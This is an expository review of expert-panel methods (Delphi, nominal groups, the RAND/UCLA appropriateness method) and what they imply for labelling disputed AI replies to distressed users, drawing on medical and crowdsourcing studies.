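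Some panellists drop out during a Delphi, and Shang cites drop-out rates from 0 to 92 percent. If dissenters leave more often than others, agreement rises even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose six of ten panellists find a response acceptable and four do not, so agreement is 60 percent. If three of the four dissenters skip the second round, agreement rises to six of seven, or 86 percent. To check for this, the organiser can compare the first-round scores of those who left and those who stayed, and report agreement with and without the missing panellists.

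The definition of consensus matters just as much. Researchers may require a certain share of panellists to agree, usually 70 to 80 percent, or a median above some value, or a narrow interquartile range. Suppose ten panellists score a response 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Seven gave it at least 7, which meets a 70 percent threshold. The median is 7, which often counts as agreement on a nine-point scale. But the interquartile range is 5, far above the 2 that researchers typically allow on a ten-point scale. The scores therefore pass the first two tests even though three panellists thought the response was bad.

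Real data give similar results. Shang describes a reanalysis of published Delphi studies in which the share of items reaching consensus ranged from 0 to 84 percent, depending on how consensus was defined. A researcher who chooses the definition after seeing the scores can therefore report almost any level of consensus. About a quarter of Delphi studies do not define consensus.

Scores are stable if they hardly change from one round to the next, whether or not the panellists agree. The panel that scored reply B 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9 might give the same scores again after reading everyone's reasons. The scores would then be stable, and the organiser could report the split as a finding. If the organiser kept going until the panel agreed, the same five people would face round after round. Shang warns that frustrated panellists may eventually agree just to finish.

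For disputed AI responses, it would usually be better to stop when scores settle and record whatever agreement or disagreement remains. Shang is cautious about this because nobody has established that stability is a valid stopping rule, and more than 70 percent of Delphi studies run a fixed number of rounds. Three rounds are commonly recommended. Statistical tests of stability can also mislead. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, looks for an overall shift between two rounds, so it may miss the change when half the panel moves up and the other half moves down. Counting how many panellists changed their scores, and by how much, avoids this problem.

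### Mapping the conflict

Some researchers use Delphi without seeking agreement. In a policy Delphi, which Turoff proposed in 1970, the organiser looks for opposing positions and the reasons behind them.

Snape, Kirkham and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, took a similar approach to a dispute over involving the public in health research. They invited 740 people; 318 answered the first questionnaire and 231 answered the second. Panellists placed themselves in one of five groups, such as clinical academics, research managers or members of the public. Between rounds they saw how each group had answered, with summaries of the comments.

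The researchers set two levels of consensus in advance. "Clear" consensus required 60 percent of panellists to endorse or reject a statement. "Critical" consensus required 70 percent, with at least 55 percent choosing the strongest option. One statement counted only as clear because 88 percent agreed but just 48 percent agreed strongly. Another counted as critical because 85 percent agreed and 62 percent agreed strongly. A threshold based only on total agreement would not have distinguished the two.

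In the first round, panellists rated 21 factors as barriers to public involvement or encouragements to it, and reached consensus on nine. In the second round, Snape and colleagues asked which of the other 12 were the most important barriers and which the most important encouragements, rather than pressing for agreement on them. Some factors came near the top of both lists. The panellists explained that the same factor could help when managed well and hinder when managed badly, so part of the apparent conflict was about circumstances.

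A clinical panel could discover something similar about crisis numbers. Panellists who want one in every reply may be thinking of a person in immediate danger, while those who object may be thinking of someone who has just started to talk. A single median would hide that difference in circumstances. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists the "loss of conditional nuance" among the common weaknesses of consensus methods. Feedback by group would also suit the three psychiatrists' outlooks, because each panellist could see whether objections came from colleagues with the same priorities or different ones. Fewer than a third of the people Snape and colleagues invited completed both rounds, which is a limitation of their study.

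### Delphi labels in machine learning

In Delphi studies related to AI, experts often settle criteria rather than labels. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025), experts from game studios helped choose the qualities used to judge stories. In *From PARIS to LE-PARIS* (2024), a panel chose topics and legal keywords for software that helps patent attorneys reply to examiners.

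In *WE model*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a rare example of Delphi used to label training data. They wanted to predict the value of a film's merchandise, and asked 20 directors, producers, critics and other film professionals to score 441 films. Each expert gave a film up to 25 points across five kinds of product, such as toys and clothes. After every round, the experts saw everyone's scores without names. A film's label became final once the standard deviation of its scores fell below 2, and the panel needed six rounds to finish.

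This rule guaranteed that every film would end in agreement, so the final agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. The rule could also hide a strong dissent. If 19 experts score a film 0 and one scores it 8, the standard deviation is only 1.7, and the film leaves the process with a label close to 0. The dataset gives only one total per film, so a model trained on it cannot distinguish films the experts agreed on at once from those that took six rounds.

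Ding and colleagues report 72.5 percent accuracy for their prediction model, but they measured it against the panel's scores. About half the films had a score of 0, so a program that always predicted 0 would have been right about half the time. Actual merchandise sales would have been a better test, at least for films with published figures.

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) involves judgments closer to those that AI developers need. Five senior software engineers ranked eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. In each of three anonymous rounds, the engineers summarised what each piece did, judged its difficulty and ranked it, then saw a summary of the group's answers and reflected on disagreements. Having to summarise the code made the snap judgments Sackman described less likely.

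Arvan and colleagues then treated the engineers' ranking as correct and compared it with 14 common measures of difficulty collected from 44 students. The time students took to answer questions about a program's inputs and outputs matched the ranking best, while the students' own difficulty ratings matched it only weakly.

Treating the panel's ranking as correct is easier to defend here, because the researchers define difficulty by what experienced engineers agree on and acknowledge that the ranking is an approximation. But there was only one panel, and each of its five engineers supplied a fifth of the judgments. Five other engineers might have ranked the eight pieces of code differently, which would change how well each measure seemed to work.

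## Nominal groups and other ways of discussing a label

Members of a Delphi panel never meet, so they can't ask each other what a comment meant. The nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven designed, brings panellists together for a few hours at most and controls when they may speak. The group is "nominal" because its members do much of the work alone.

### The four steps

McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe the standard procedure.

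1. Each panellist silently writes down ideas in response to a question, for up to 20 minutes. Everyone then has something on paper before a senior or talkative colleague can steer them.
2. The panellists take turns to read out one idea each, and the facilitator copies it onto a board word for word. They keep going round until nobody has anything new. They may not discuss the ideas yet, so one person cannot take over and nobody can talk an idea down before the list is complete.
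3. The group goes through the list, asks what each idea means and merges duplicates if everyone agrees. This helps to stop people voting on ideas they have misunderstood.
4. Each panellist privately ranks the ideas, often choosing five and giving five points to the most important. The facilitator adds up the points. Because the vote is private, people can abandon a position they have defended aloud without having to say so.

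The second and third steps can take half an hour each, and the vote about ten minutes. Researchers have run groups of up to 14 people, but the recommended maximum is seven.

Members of a nominal group vote privately, but everyone knows who said what in the discussion. McMillan and colleagues warn that people with less power may not contradict those with more. Organisers therefore usually invite people of similar status or hold separate meetings. A developer who wanted both psychiatrists and helpline volunteers to judge replies to distressed users might need two groups, and neither would hear the other's reasons.

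McMillan and colleagues compare the nominal group technique with Delphi on practical grounds. A Delphi can include more people, wherever they live. A nominal group gives a result the same day if everyone can attend, and members of the public may find a meeting easier than a complicated questionnaire. Delphi has shown no consistent advantage in accuracy over other structured methods, so there is little reason to prefer either on that basis.

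### A nominal group on one reply

The standard technique produces a ranked list of ideas, so it needs some adapting to produce a label. Suppose five clinicians disagree about response B, which offers the distressed man one sentence of sympathy and a crisis number. They could use this timetable.

| Step | Minutes | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exchange | 3 | A private score from 1 to 9 for "This is an acceptable reply" |
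| Work in silence | 5 | Each clinician's reasons for and against |
| Take turns | 5 | One shared list, such as "gives him something to do tonight", "never asks if he is in danger", "the number may not work where he lives" |
| Clarify | 10 | What each reason means, and which facts someone should check |
| Vote in private | 2 | A second score from 1 to 9, and the three most important reasons |

The first score is an addition to the standard procedure, and it preserves an independent rating from before the discussion.

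The meeting takes 25 minutes, which adds up to just over two hours of clinicians' time per reply. A hundred replies would take about 208 hours. When each label takes this long, the list of reasons may be more useful than the label, because the developer can use it to improve the rubric for thousands of other items.

Extra context may settle some disputes without a meeting. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) cites research in which people sometimes reversed their judgment of whether a comment was toxic after seeing the post it replied to. The developer should therefore share any facts the panel lacks, such as the man's country, before the discussion starts.

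### Discussion when there is a right answer

Experiments with online crowd workers give more direct evidence about how discussion affects labels. None of those below used the full nominal group technique, but they tested parts of it, such as writing down a reason, hearing someone else's and voting again in private. The evidence is clearest where the researchers could check labels against an answer that did not depend on the workers' opinions.

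Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The answer depends on official guidelines that are trickier than they sound. A national politician counts as having lived in the country they serve, but working somewhere is not enough. Some workers wrote a justification for their answer, and workers who had given the opposite answer then read it and could change their own.

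On 20 hard sentences, this procedure reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for a latent-label model and 58 percent for majority vote at the same cost. Adding more votes barely helped, because most workers got the same sentences wrong. But the right answer to all 20 sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have looked like better reasoning.

A separate test on ten of the sentences suggests that writing a reason helps even before anyone reads it. Workers who only gave answers were right 59 percent of the time, while those who also had to justify their answers were right 66 percent of the time before seeing any counterargument and 71 percent afterwards. More than half of the gain therefore came while workers were still working alone, which favours the silent first step in a nominal group. The researchers could not rule out that the longer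 task had kept better workers.

Reading other people's arguments could mislead workers. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments persuaded to correct a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some arguments themselves. After reading these better-written arguments, 46 percent of workers changed their answers, compared with 20 percent after reading other workers' arguments. The changes were about equally likely to be right in both cases.

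*Cicero* (2018) replaced the written counterargument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed, using the same 20 sentences plus three others. Workers' accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after live discussion and by 6.8 points after reading a single counterargument. The groups were small, with 38 workers in the live chats and 12 in the comparison group. Each chat took 225 seconds of worker time, while reading and reconsidering took 14. At those rates, 10,000 disputed items would take about 625 hours of worker time with live chat and 38 hours with written counterarguments.

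In a second task, 12 workers had to find the one word that matched some clues and avoided others. Their accuracy rose from 67 to 99 percent after discussion. In this kind of puzzle, a worker who has seen the answer can easily show it to someone else. The workers also earned a bonus for ending each chat with the right answer. *Cicero* itself advises against using discussion for most training data, because a larger number of imperfect labels may be better value. It recommends saving discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

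### Discussion when nobody can check

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of task. One was again about where people had lived or died, and 25 of its sentences had known answers. The other was about whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, and used reviews on which earlier raters had split three to two.

The researchers recruited 316 workers and put them into groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed item. The workers chatted by text under invented names in two sessions an hour apart. Each worker then answered again in private and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label.

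On the sentences with known answers, discussion made individual workers more accurate. Two small control groups, of 26 and 24 people, reconsidered their answers without discussing them. Neither improved detectably, even though one group saw who had disagreed. So the arguments seem to have mattered more than knowing that others disagreed. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, however, because Schaekermann and colleagues left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", and the workers who chose that option may have been the most likely to be wrong.

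Workers still reached agreement on the sarcasm task, where nobody could measure accuracy. After controlling for the causes that workers gave for each dispute, the researchers found that disputes over sarcasm were slightly more likely to end in agreement than disputes over the sentences, though the difference could be due to chance. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that a question has a right answer.

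Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste.

Schaekermann and colleagues also argue that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. When two workers faced one dissenter, the group ended up with the majority's original view about half the time. The remaining cases include groups that stayed divided, so this doesn't show how often a lone dissenter won the others over. The workers also had a reason to agree, since they could earn an extra 50 cents when the whole group chose the right answer.

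### Specialists and retinal images

Eye specialists have long used adjudication to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Developers use the agreed grades to train and test AI systems, much as they would a consensus label for a chatbot's reply. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, noted that people usually accept adjudication to full consensus as the best standard, but that researchers had not compared it extensively with the alternatives.

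Simple voting can leave disagreements unresolved. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded 670 eyes. They were unanimous on 385 but gave three different grades to 28, which went to adjudication. Agreement was much rarer among the 36 patients whose disease was worse than mild, with the specialists agreeing fully on severity for only two.

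Adjudication often means a senior person decides. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists separately graded images from Liberia, and a senior eye doctor settled their disagreements. That doctor's decisions became part of the standard for judging the AI. The procedure is quick, but the label on each disputed image is one person's opinion.

Regular meetings can also teach people to grade alike. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled disagreements between trainee specialists every week. After eight meetings, the trainees' kappa for severity was about 0.9. Agreement on how much of the retina had lost its blood supply was only moderate, with an ICC of 0.49. The trainees may also have picked up any biases the senior specialist had.

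Whether a patient has diabetic eye disease does not depend on the graders' opinions, so further tests or later symptoms could in principle show which grader was right. But a study that uses the adjudicated grade as the correct answer cannot show that adjudication improved accuracy.

### Deliberation after an AI debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with known answers, asking 507 non-experts about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Most participants read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false. They chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

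Confidence-weighted voting, which gives more confident people's votes more weight, had the highest accuracy. If two people choose the false statement with confidence of 40 and 35, and a third chooses the true one with confidence of 90, the true statement wins by 90 to 75. Across 72 groups of three, accuracy under this rule rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

That increase came from reading the debate, since accuracy under an ordinary majority vote rose by just as much, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. After the debate, weighting by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than majority voting did, 47 compared with 45. The members of these groups had not voted together either, because the researchers assembled the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate.

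In another part of the study, people read a debate and answered, then joined a text chat of two to four people with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes before answering again individually. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, even though accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Six people corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one.

Carro and colleagues required a joint answer only from AI judges, not from people. They instructed the judges to start with either a correct or a mistaken belief about the subject. Uniform panels were copies of one older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed five models, and each judge had an invented identity with details such as a religion and a political party.

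| Panel | Joint answer required? | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, groups of 2–4 | No | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 3 AI judges, uniform | No | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 AI judges, uniform | Yes | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 7 AI judges, uniform | No | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 7 AI judges, diverse | No | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The row with a required joint answer counts panel decisions, and the other rows count individual answers. The AI judges began near 50 percent because the researchers had given about half of them the mistaken belief.

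Requiring a joint answer lowered accuracy by about five points, a statistically significant drop. However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1 percent of cases, or about 16 panels. In all, 24 panels went from a correct majority to a wrong or missing answer, so the scoring rule could explain up to two thirds of those losses. For a developer, a panel's failure to agree is much less harmful than a confident wrong label.

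The pressure on minorities is clearer. In uniform panels of three that did not need a joint answer, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 percent of the time and judges in the majority 8 percent. When the panels needed a joint answer, the rates were 54 and 5 percent.

In uniform panels, minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up more often than those who started with a wrong answer corrected it. The rates were 25.8 and 17.7 percent in panels of three, and 16.5 and 8.6 percent in panels of seven. Diverse panels reversed the pattern, with rates of 18.7 and 25.8 percent in panels of three, and 11.1 and 27.8 percent in panels of seven. The reversal was statistically significant only for the panels of seven.

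These figures may not apply directly to clinicians. An AI judge that changes its answer may just be dropping a belief it was told to adopt, and the study cannot separate the effect of mixing models from that of the invented identities. Still, the result is some reason for developers to avoid drawing a whole panel from one clinic or one school of therapy.

### Information or conformity

Discussion produced large gains in *Cicero* and none among Carro and colleagues' human participants, even though both tasks had right answers. The most likely explanation is that the *Cicero* workers had more to tell one another. A worker who had understood the rule about national politicians could quote it to a partner who had overlooked it. Researchers who read the chats about the sentences attributed 79 percent of changed answers to a convincing argument and 18 percent to a better understanding of the rules.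 Carro and colleagues' participants were all non-experts who had just read the same debate, so few of them would have had anything to add.

Schaekermann and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Among disputes that ended in agreement, those that workers attributed to missing context were more likely to end in the correct answer. Groups that thought they needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, presumably because no member had that expertise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since workers named the cause after the discussion, and the outcome may have influenced what they named.

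A new argument can also be false, as the MicroTalk prototype showed. Discussion is therefore safest when the other participants can check what they hear, as they could with the warning about lithium and ibuprofen. Clinicians who disagree about whether a sentence of sympathy sounds dismissive can't look up the answer.

The written list from a nominal group offers a simple way to tell whether panellists who changed their scores learned something or just gave in. Anyone who changes their score in the second round can mark the reason on the list that changed their mind. If several people move toward the majority and none can name a reason they hadn't already considered, the organiser should trust the first scores more than the second. People may come up with a reason afterwards, but others can at least examine the one they pick.

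### A private vote or a joint answer

A serious argument for requiring a panel to agree is that the majority must then answer a dissenter it could otherwise outvote. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which requiring unanimity led to more conflict and more changes of mind. It also left jurors more confident in the verdict, but that is a doubtful benefit if confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same.

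However, results from the AI panels suggest that minority members make most of the extra changes, whether or not they are right. With a private vote, a dissenter can listen to everyone and still disagree without social consequences.

For disputed AI responses, discussion followed by a private vote seems the better choice. The clarification step can partly replace a unanimity rule if the facilitator makes the majority respond to every reason on the list before anyone votes. Schaekermann and colleagues' "irresolvable" option is also worth copying because it lets panellists say that the question has no single answer instead of picking a side. A panel on response B might then return three votes for "acceptable", one for "unacceptable" and one for "irresolvable". The clinicians do not have to pretend that they agreed, and the developer can still reduce the votes to one label if training requires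 it.

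## The RAND/UCLA method: rating without having to agree

Panellists in the RAND/UCLA method also discuss the items in a meeting and then score them individually. If they still disagree, the organiser classes the item as "uncertain" rather than pressing them to agree or adopting the majority's answer.

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed the method in the 1980s to find out whether doctors were performing surgery on people who didn't need it. Doctors performed certain procedures far more often in some regions than in others, so the researchers suspected overuse. The researchers hoped to settle the question from published studies, but gave up after examining the reports on six procedures (Shekelle, *Appropriateness criteria*, 2008). The studies did not cover most of the situations in which doctors might use a procedure. Trials also often take place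 under ideal conditions, as Brook, Chassin and colleagues note in *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* (1991). The researchers therefore asked experts to fill the gaps.

Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, argue that the RAND/UCLA method aims to detect agreement rather than produce it, so it is not really a consensus method. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, contrast it with the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, whose panels stayed behind closed doors until they agreed on a statement. In their view, the result was often the "lowest common denominator".

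### A grid of specific cases

The organisers first review the research, so that every panellist works from the same evidence. Fitch and colleagues allow at least six months for this if there is no earlier review to build on. Meanwhile, clinicians write a grid of scenarios by combining the facts a doctor would weigh. One scenario for heart procedures described a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test and low to moderate surgical risk.

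Each scenario must be specific enough that one answer suits every patient who fits it. Past grids ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000, and anything above 2,000 is hard to manage.

A grid for replies to distressed users might combine three levels of danger (no sign, ambiguous, a stated plan), whether the AI knows the user's country, and whether the user already has professional help. Each of those 12 situations could have four kinds of reply, depending on whether the reply asks about danger and whether it gives a crisis number. The panel would rate 48 scenarios, and its ratings would apply to any number of real conversations.

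*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to test medical advice from AI. The researchers took 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, such as ordering a urine test. Physicians rated the actions on a modified RAND/UCLA scale, giving 12,747 ratings, or three per action. The researchers could then score any AI system by which actions it recommended and which it left out, and they tested 45 language models and four clinical tools. The physicians' scores were within two points of each other for 95.5 percent of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but we can infer little from that figure about their agreement on actions in the middle of the scale.

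### Two rounds of scores

The panellists, typically nine, first rate every scenario at home. A score of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean the two are about equal or the panellist cannot tell. Panellists give their own judgment rather than guess what other experts would say. They imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital, and ignore cost. These instructions are much more definite than those given to InstructGPT's labellers.

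The panel then meets for a day or two. Each panellist receives a sheet showing their own scores and how many colleagues gave each score. A moderator leads a discussion of the scenarios with the most scattered scores, without identifying the outliers. Everyone then rates every scenario again. Coulter and colleagues report that the scores usually move closer together in this round.

By the manual's estimates, each panellist would need about seven hours to read the evidence for a grid of 600 scenarios and four hours for the first ratings. With a two-day meeting, nine panellists would spend a combined 240 hours or so, or about 24 minutes per scenario. The nominal group spent more than two hours of clinicians' time on response B alone. However, the scenarios in these grids are only a line or two long, and panellists would need more time to read full AI responses.

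### When panellists picture different cases

Fitch and colleagues want the second round to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. Sometimes panellists disagree because they have pictured different patients. The moderator can ask whether this has happened, and the panel can split the scenario if necessary.

In the manual's example, a grid for heart procedures put patients with negative stress tests in the same category as those with inconclusive ones. The panellists decided that they judged the two groups differently, so they rated them separately. The sample rating sheet then shows a 7 ("appropriate") for inconclusive tests and a 6 ("uncertain") for negative ones.

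Clinicians judging response B could split their case in the same way, scoring B once for a man in immediate danger and once for a man who only wants to talk. If they all found B appropriate for the first man and inappropriate for the second, they would agree about B and would only need to know whether the man is in danger. That would be an argument for response A, which asks him.

A panel could keep splitting a scenario until each part was too narrow to be useful. Fitch and colleagues advise moderators to wait until most of the panel sees a need before splitting one. Panellists sometimes ask for a split, then realise after more discussion that it wouldn't change their scores.

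### From scores to a result

The organiser classifies each scenario by its second-round scores. A median of 7 to 9 makes the scenario appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. If the panellists disagree, the scenario is uncertain whatever its median. In a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three panellists scored the scenario from 1 to 3 and at least three scored it from 7 to 9.

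Counting works less well for other panel sizes, so researchers in Madrid developed a continuous test. It uses the 30th and 70th percentiles of the scores, L and U. The panel disagrees if

U − L > 2.35 + 1.5 × |M − 5|

where M is the midpoint between L and U, and |M − 5| is its distance from the middle of the scale. The right-hand side is the limit, which is lowest when the scores are balanced around 5 and rises as they shift toward either end.

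Suppose four panellists score an AI response 2 and five score it 8. L is 2 and U is 8, so the range is 6. The midpoint is 5, so the limit is only 2.35. Because the range exceeds the limit, the panel disagrees and the response is classed as uncertain, even though the median is 8 and the majority finds it acceptable.

The two tests don't always give the same result, as these examples show.

| Nine scores | Median | Result by counting | Range and limit | Result by the continuous test |
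|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 2s, five 8s | 8 | Uncertain | 6 and 2.35 | Uncertain |
| Three 2s, six 8s | 8 | Uncertain | 3.6 and 4.15 | Appropriate |
| Four 4s, five 9s | 9 | Appropriate | 5 and 4.6 | Uncertain |
| Two 2s, seven 8s | 8 | Appropriate | 0 and 6.85 | Appropriate |

The Madrid researchers chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 because those values best reproduced the results of counting in real panels. The two tests gave different results in 96 of 5,566 scenarios. This shows that the continuous test closely matches counting, but not that either uses the right threshold. Researchers who examined the differences thought the continuous test made more sense. For AI safety data, though, the second row of the table is a reason to prefer counting, because a third of that panel found the response unacceptable.

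Neither test treats a single dissenting score as disagreement. In the lithium example, the first-round scores were 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2. The interpercentile range is 0.8 and the limit is 4.75, so the continuous test would class the dangerous reply as appropriate. The fifth panellist can try to prevent that only in the discussion.

A small error in the formula can also make every dispute look like agreement. *Modulate Obesity and relateD metabolic complIcations For Yielding improvements in IBD outcomes*, a plan for a panel on bowel disease, divides the range by the limit and counts a result of 1 or more as disagreement. But its printed formula, possibly because of a misprint, multiplies 1.5 by the midpoint itself instead of by the midpoint's distance from 5. The four-to-five split then gives 0.61, which counts as agreement. On a nine-point scale, the result can never reach 1, so a developer who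 copied the formula would never find a disputed item.

A response can be "uncertain" because of its median or because of disagreement, and the developer should record which.

Researchers can also check a grid for contradictions. In a Spanish study of heart procedures with about 2,000 scenarios, they found 90 possible contradictions. For example, it would be odd to rate a procedure appropriate after a negative stress test but inappropriate for the same patient after a positive one. Most of the 90 were borderline cases, where a small shift in one or two panellists' scores could have changed the result. The panel met again and changed some of the results.

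### Appropriate or necessary

Some RAND/UCLA panels add a third round to rate whether the appropriate procedures are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of giving the patient a benefit that isn't small.

AI developers could use the same distinction. The raters who strongly preferred B may believe that any reply to a distressed user must give a crisis number. The others may have no objection to a number but not think it essential. If asked, all five might agree that giving a number is appropriate and disagree only about whether it is necessary. A comparison between A and B cannot show this. Psychiatrists A and C, who disagreed about reminders that the user is talking to an AI, might have a similar dispute.

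### Whether another panel would agree

*The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) tested how much the results depend on the panel. It studied coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each, three panels of nine experts, drawn at random from nominees of specialist societies, independently rated the same scenarios.

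| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether revascularisation was inappropriate (overuse) | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Whether hysterectomy was inappropriate (overuse) | 70–88% | 0.51 |
| Whether revascularisation was necessary (underuse) | 92–93% | 0.83 |

The kappas for overuse are almost the same, although the heart panels agreed much more often. A rough calculation suggests the heart panels classed only about one scenario in 18 as inappropriate, so they would have agreed on most scenarios by chance. Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable when they have solid research to work from, as the heart panels did. The percentages of agreement support this, but the kappas for overuse do not.

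Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's results to real patients. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, so the apparent rate of overuse could double depending on the panel. The share classed as necessary varied by 20 percent. They called the method "far from perfect" and concluded that it may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not decide an individual's care by itself. By the same reasoning, one panel's ratings are better suited to comparing two AI models than to estimating how often either gives unacceptable replies.

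*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) also reports moderate agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 for 2,894 scenarios. One panel consisted of eye specialists. The other two had a mix of specialties, and one of them met while the other worked by mail. On 1,020 real operations, the eye specialists and the mixed panel that met each found 92 percent appropriate. The postal panel found only 70 percent appropriate, mainly because it classed 26 percent as uncertain. The real operations fitted only 259 of the scenarios, so most of the scenarios the panels rated never arose in the sample. A developer could avoid this by building the scenarios from real conversations.

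The postal panel's doubts may be due to the lack of discussion, but the panel also had different members. Washington and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared a postal panel with three that had met. Kappa between the two methods was 0.57 for overuse of revascularisation, 0.70 for overuse of hysterectomy and 0.76 for underuse of revascularisation, which is about the same as the agreement among panels that meet. Only three of 636 hysterectomy cases were rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate by the other.

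*Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) used the parallel panels to estimate the method's error rates. For revascularisation, the method detected 68 percent of inappropriate cases and cleared 99 percent of the others. For hysterectomy, the figures were 89 and 86 percent. If 10 percent of hysterectomies were inappropriate, a panel with those error rates would rate about 21 or 22 percent as inappropriate. But these estimates, like those of Dawid-Skene, come from comparing judges with each other, so a mistake that all three panels shared would count as a correct rating.

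Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, reviewed 37 studies. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.81 when researchers repeated the ratings over time, and between 0.52 and 0.83 when they compared panels. Shekelle co-wrote the review, so it is not entirely independent.

AI developers could run parallel panels too. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth* plans two online panels so that researchers can compare their results. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods*, another study plan, treats 70 percent agreement between panels as acceptable and also aims for a kappa above 0.4. Kappa is the more useful test because it corrects for chance agreement.

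The results of an AI evaluation can depend on who judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges all rated the same 31 medical answers appropriate. One clinician objected to eight of them (74 percent agreement) and another to five (84 percent).

### Keeping uncertain items in AI data

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell how urgently someone needs medical care, and it keeps disputed cases. Twenty emergency physicians rated 667 cases, five to a case, on a scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. The researchers classed 217 cases as ambiguous because the ratings were too far apart.

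For these cases, they compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings instead of treating one answer as correct. None of the 12 models came close to matching the physicians' spread. The models' answers generally varied less, and a test with only majority labels could not have revealed this mismatch.

Linzmayer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to clinical uncertainty. However, the physicians rated the cases independently and did not discuss them or rate them again. Some of the disagreement in the 217 cases may come from slips, or from details that the physicians filled in differently. A RAND/UCLA meeting would probably have resolved some of these disagreements, and those that remained would be better evidence of real uncertainty.

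### Evidence from patients' outcomes

Medical researchers have compared some of the panels' judgments with patients' outcomes. Fitch and colleagues describe a study of patients for whom revascularisation was necessary according to a panel's criteria. Those who had the procedure were less likely to die and reported less chest pain than those who did not. The researchers adjusted the death rates for other differences between the groups, but the patients who didn't have the procedure may still have been sicker in ways the records didn't show.

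A panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, provides a better test. When it met in 1984, there had been only one randomised trial of the operation, and six more followed over the next 14 years. They confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30 percent of real operations, and refuted none. This is good evidence that expert judgment can go beyond the available research, though the trials did not test the panel's ratings for the remaining operations.

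Panels on AI responses have no comparable record. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* (Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo, 2021) describes a study that also used the method without one. Fourteen panellists rated 53 recommendations on how to obtain informed consent for medical research. After two rounds, the researchers classified 42 as appropriate and 11 as uncertain. They used a stricter rule than the original, treating a recommendation as uncertain unless the panel clearly agreed. Under the original rule, all 53 would have been appropriate.

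Fons-Martinez and colleagues conclude that the method "has demonstrated validity" for ethical recommendations. Their study doesn't show this, because they did not check whether following the recommendations helped anyone understand what they were consenting to. The team behind the guidelines also explained its reasoning at the meeting, which may have raised the scores.

A developer could start collecting outcome evidence by copying the carotid comparison. Before a study measures whether replies like B discourage people from seeking help, a panel could predict the result for each scenario in the grid. If the predictions were accurate, the developer would have some reason to trust the panel on similar questions that nobody had studied.

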